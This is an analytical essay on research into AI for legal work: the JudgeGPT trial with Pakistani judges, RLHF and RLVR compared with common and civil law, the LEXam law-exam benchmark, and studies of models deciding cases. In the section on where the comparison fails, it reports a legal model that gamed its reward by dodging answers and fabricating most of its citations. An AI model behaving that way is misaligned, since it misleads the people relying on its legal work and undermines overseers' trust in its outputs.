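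GPT-5-mini might also be biased towards prose that resembles its own. As a check, two experienced Pakistani lawyers each compared 90 of the pairs without knowing who wrote the judgments or which came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When both lawyers preferred the same judgment, the model's choice matched theirs 75.9% of the time. The lawyers therefore agreed with the model about as often as with each other, but that is a modest standard because they disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of the pairs. The paper does not report whether the lawyers themselves preferred the later judgments of trained judges, which would be a more direct test of whether quality improved.

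The fall in legal references deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. A drop of 2.9 from an average of 7.4 is almost 40%, and this is the only one of the five measures with a joint p-value below 0.05. The researchers say the number does not fall significantly, which is true of each group with access taken separately. The drop is surprising for a tool whose main feature is finding precedents. But the evidence is shaky, because another table in the paper shows no significant effect and an average of about 125 references, a difference that is not explained.

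The results also do not support a warning in the paper's ethics appendix that access to AI without targeted training may reduce the quality of judgments. The estimate for judges with generic training is positive, at 40 points, but its standard error is 34 points, so it provides almost no evidence either way.

### Bias in the language of judgments

The researchers also used GPT-5-mini to look for biased language in 4,252 judgments. It scored each judgment from 0 to 3 for reasoning hostile to women, and again for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. They instructed the model to cite specific wording and not to treat the ordinary application of Islamic family law as bias.

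Across 487 judges, neither the gender nor the religion bias score changed significantly. With targeted training, the gender score was 0.009 points higher than the control group's average of 0.261, and the religion score was 0.030 points lower than the control group's average of 0.415. These estimates are not very precise. The standard error for gender is 0.076, so the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 0.16, more than half the control group's average. Mehmood and colleagues checked the quality scores against human readers but do not report doing so for the bias scores.

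A judge can write a judgment in neutral language and still grant bail less often to women or to members of a religious minority. AI editing could make such bias harder to see by removing offensive wording without changing the decision. The paper's conclusion mentions finding no increase in bias in case outcomes, but the test the paper reports covers only language. A comparison of outcomes with and without JudgeGPT, along the lines of Ash's study of Indian courts, would show much more about whether the tool affects who wins.

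## Which legal questions and tasks suit a model

Ash's most practical advice on what to use a language model for comes from the JudgeGPT course, in which he and his coauthors favoured improving and summarizing texts over open legal questions. Mehmood and colleagues tested the tool as an aid to judges, who remained responsible for every decision and for checking the answers. In *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test built from law exams, Ash and his 16 coauthors warn more broadly that nobody should rely on current LLMs for legal decisions without qualified human oversight.

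In a 2026 book chapter, summarized on his website, Ash proposes legal AI systems that combine several models, some trained for rules and others for standards. A rule, such as a filing deadline, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as reasonable care, requires judgment in each case. The website does not cover where a human judge would fit into such a system, or whether Ash thinks a model should ever decide a case alone.

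### Two training methods and two legal traditions

The proposal is based on a comparison between legal traditions and two ways of training an LLM. Both training methods start with a model that can already write fluent answers. The model answers many requests, each answer is scored, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The methods differ in where the score comes from.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences:

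1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people rank them.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a number *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%.
3. The original model answers new requests, and the reward model scores the answers in place of a person.
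4. Training raises the probability of answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces people's preferences with an objective check:

1. Developers collect tasks with answers that a program can check, such as sums or pieces of code.
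2. The model writes several answers to each task, usually with its reasoning.
3. The program gives 1 point to each answer that passes and 0 to each that fails.
4. Training favours answers that beat the group's average. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so in a simple version the passing answers count as +0.75 and the failing ones as −0.25.

Ash likens RLHF to the common law, the tradition of England, the United States and Pakistan, where judges reason by analogy from earlier decisions. An RLHF model learns from many answers ranked by people, and its response to a new request falls between the answers people liked for similar requests. He likens RLVR to civil law, the tradition of France, Germany and Switzerland, where a court starts from a written code and works through its conditions. In his account, RLVR models follow structured steps faithfully. He would therefore use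 RLVR models to check compliance with clear rules and RLHF models to apply standards.

### One lawsuit with both kinds of question

Suppose a customer loses a lawsuit against a shop and appeals. The law allows 30 days for an appeal. The court gave its judgment on 3 March, and the appeal arrived on 4 April. If counting starts on the day after the judgment, the last day was 2 April and the appeal is two days late. A developer can generate thousands of problems like this with different dates and calculate the right answer to each, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits this kind of task well.

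The question of whether the shop took reasonable care is harder. Suppose the water had been there for 20 minutes on a rainy day. One earlier court held a shop liable for a puddle it had left for an hour, and another excused a shop that had left one for five minutes. No program can check which case is closer, but experienced lawyers can read two answers and say which one handles the comparison better. With enough of these rankings, a model could learn what lawyers find convincing.

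Even the deadline can require judgment, because many courts can accept a late appeal for a good reason. If the customer was in hospital on 2 April, someone has to decide whether that reason is good enough. This is a standard attached to a rule, and Ash's system would need to detect it and pass the question from one model to the other. Otherwise, it could calculate the date correctly and still reject an appeal that the court should have heard. An ordinary program would be safer than any LLM for the date arithmetic alone. The LLM is more useful for finding the dates in the file and working out which deadline applies.

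### Where the comparison fails

A precedent has authority because a court with the power to decide the case made it and gave reasons. A later judge can read those reasons and explain why a new case is different. The people who rank answers for RLHF have no such authority. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining the two training methods, notes that these rankers' judgments usually lack explicit criteria. After training, nobody can trace an answer back to the rankings behind it. An RLHF model might often reach the same result as a common-law judge, but its training gives the losing side nothing like a precedent to read and challenge.

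Civil law also doesn't correspond closely to clear rules. The German Civil Code requires good faith, one of the most open standards in law, while common-law countries have tax statutes full of exact thresholds. Pakistan's trial judges use both precedents and procedural codes. These examples weaken the analogy more than they weaken the advice, because lawyers in any country can sort questions into rules and standards.

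Ash's claim that RLVR models follow structured reasoning faithfully holds only if the check used in training measures the right thing. *Better Call Reward* describes a legal model whose reward depended on surface features of the answer. The model learned to avoid answering, and 89.3% of its citations after training were hallucinations, many with slightly altered names of real landmark cases. A check on a filing date would not have this problem, but most legal work has no equally simple check, and even a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning.

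Developers can combine the two methods, and many current LLMs are trained with both. *RLBFF* turns written feedback into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the information is accurate, and uses the answers to guide the reward. Scale AI uses checklists in a similar way for problems without a single right answer. For the wet floor, a checklist could include whether the answer cites real cases and whether it considers how long the water had been there. This would make parts of a standard checkable, but not the final judgment about what was reasonable.

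A more modest version of Ash's proposal still holds, in which a task's suitability for a model depends on whether anyone can check the answer. The JudgeGPT course gave similar advice, recommending tasks where the judge could easily spot an error.

### LEXam: law exams as a test

LEXam contains 7,537 questions from 340 exams that the University of Zurich's law faculty set between 2016 and 2023. The questions, some in English and some in German, come from 116 courses on Swiss, European and international law. There are 2,841 that need a written answer and 4,696 that are multiple choice. The written questions come with a professor's model answer, so answers can earn credit for the steps in an argument as well as its conclusion.

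Three LLMs grade each written answer against the professor's, and the lowest grade counts. To check this method, three legally trained coauthors graded the same 50 answers, and their grades differed by about 2 points out of 10 on average. Fan and colleagues then compared each coauthor's grade with the average of the other two. The combined LLM grade was closer to that average than the coauthor's grade was on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. The LLMs therefore seem to grade about as well as one expert, at least on this small sample.

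GPT-5 had the highest score on written questions, at 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.4. GPT-4o, from the same family as the models behind JudgeGPT, scored 56.9. The larger version of Apertus, an open Swiss model that Ash helped to build, scored 34.7. Courts might like Apertus because its training data and methods are public, but on this evidence it would be a weak legal assistant. Taking the lowest of the three graders' marks lowers every model's score. Each grader alone gave GPT-5 between 76 and 78.

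The multiple-choice scores look worse still. With 16 options, GPT-5.2 got 52.5% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 52.4%, compared with about 6% for guessing. In a separate test on 385 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69% with four options to 36% with 32. Fan and colleagues see such drops as a sign that models rely partly on guesswork and misleading cues, but arithmetic may explain much of the drop. Each of these questions has five statements, which can be right or wrong in 32 combinations, so with 32 options the model must judge all five correctly. A model that judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right about 35% of the time.

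In a very small comparison with people, a bachelor's student got 60% and a lawyer with doctoral-level training got 80% on 30 four-option questions about Swiss law. Fan and colleagues suggest that people with advanced legal training seem to outperform the tested reasoning models on these questions. But only one lawyer took part, and with 30 questions the margin of error on the lawyer's score is roughly 14 points either way.

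LEXam also allows a rough test of Ash's ideas about training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, but R1 had much more training with verifiable rewards.

| Type of question | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer (score out of 100) | 52.5 | 55.9 |
| 4 options | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| 8 options | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| 16 options | 28.9% | 36.9% |
| 32 options | 16.0% | 24.9% |

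R1's advantage is largest on the harder multiple-choice questions, which have a definite answer and are hard to get right by guessing. This fits Ash's view of what RLVR is good for. But R1 also did slightly better on written answers, so these results are no reason to avoid RLVR models for open questions. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways and the written questions mix rules with standards.

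One sample question shows how much interpretation a legal code can need. Two people living in Switzerland and one living in France sign a contract with an arbitration clause, and one of the Swiss residents wants to bring a claim against the other. The question is whether Switzerland's law on international arbitration applies. The law requires at least one party to live abroad, but "party" could mean a party to the contract or a party to the dispute. The professor follows the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which looked at the parties to the dispute, and notes that this reading is contested. The answer therefore depends on a precedent, even though Switzerland is a civil-law country. One LLM cited the wrong article, answered a different question and received 0.2 out of 1.

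Switzerland has since changed this law, and from 2021 the relevant parties are those to the arbitration agreement. An LLM could lose marks for applying the current version. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that new legislation may have made some of their model answers outdated.

Newer models have replaced all the ones that produced these scores. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5 first on LegalBench, an older collection of mostly short legal tasks, with 88.6% in October 2026, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Current models would probably do better on LEXam too, but a high score on short tasks doesn't show how much better they would be at long written arguments.

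### Models in the judge's place

Other researchers have gone further than Ash and asked models to decide cases. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, in *Judge AI* (2025), gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, the opposite of what the judges had done. Posner and Saran also tried prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, without success.

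If sympathy was legally irrelevant, GPT-4o, unlike the judges, followed the law. That is only one case, though, and in other areas, such as sentencing, the law often requires judges to consider a defendant's circumstances. The result also only partly fits Ash's analogy. GPT-4o had extensive RLHF training and followed precedent, as he would expect, but it showed little of the sensitivity to context that makes RLHF attractive for standards.

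Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), is more directly relevant to his proposal. They gave GPT-5 a dispute about which US state's law governed a car accident, again taken from an experiment with federal judges. In some versions the court had to apply a rule and in others a standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the 61 judges did so less often. GPT-5 therefore handled both kinds of question without the division of labour that Ash recommends. But the standard had a correct answer on those facts, and the experiment could not have counted errors otherwise. Standards cause the most trouble when good lawyers disagree about the answer, and this experiment cannot show how GPT-5 would handle such a case.

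Two cases are a narrow basis for conclusions about how models judge. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) examine more broadly the conflict between following a rule and doing justice in the particular case. They compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Because the study covers several models and many situations, it is better suited to distinguishing a general tendency of LLMs from a quirk of one model or case.

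*Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) divides the work differently from Ash, favouring AI for simple, repetitive cases and suggesting its use as a "sparring partner" for the judge in complex ones. This has a practical advantage over sorting by rules and standards, because a court can often tell that a case is routine before analysing every legal question in it. It also gives the model a useful role in hard cases without relying on it for the final answer.

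### Objections and conditions

Some critics think LLMs are too unreliable for judges to use in chambers. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, the law professor Jonathan H. Choi (2026) tested LLMs as interpreters of legal language. He found that their answers could change with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. A judge could therefore keep rewording the prompt or switching models until they got the answer they wanted.

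This objection applies little to correcting grammar, where the judge can see every change. It applies more to legal research, although a judge can open the cited cases. It is strongest against Ash's idea of using RLHF models to apply standards. If two phrasings of the same facts produce different answers about what was reasonable, the judge has no independent way to tell which is right. Separate training might make the answers more consistent, but Ash would have to test that.

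A more basic objection is that using a model to interpret the law is illegitimate even when its answers are good. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom described asking ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and suggested that LLMs might help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. Critics can reply that a judge holds public office and must give reasons that others can appeal, while a model's answer depends on training choices made by a private company.

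Ash's work on assistance mostly avoids this problem, because someone who asks for a shorter summary is not asking what the law means. His proposal for standards does raise it, because a model trained with RLHF gets its idea of "reasonable care" from the people who ranked its answers. Pakistani judges could do the ranking for a Pakistani tool, which would help, but they would not all agree. Ash's research on politics suggests one way to deal with disagreement. He and his coauthors trained models on 100,000 comments by candidates for the Swiss parliament to represent different parties' views, and developed a method for producing balanced overviews. A legal tool could likewise present several defensible readings of a standard and let the judge choose.

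The practical risk is that judges ask for more than the designers intended, as they did in the one-fifth of JudgeGPT prompts that delegated substantive work. The Supreme Court of Pakistan addressed this risk in a judgment that Mehmood and colleagues date to 2024. It described JudgeGPT as tailored to the country's statutes and case law, but told judges to verify the references it produces and to preserve human oversight. One of the court's own justices, Mansoor Ali Shah, had given the researchers guidance and support in developing the tool. A 2025 UN General Assembly report similarly calls for judges to remain responsible for any use of AI and to receive training in how it works. It cites the Pakistani trial as the kind of study that could measure AI's effect on judges' productivity and the quality of their rulings.

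The duty to verify is much easier to meet for some tasks than for others. A judge can confirm in a minute or two that a cited case exists, but checking whether a model has applied a standard well means thinking through the question again, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.
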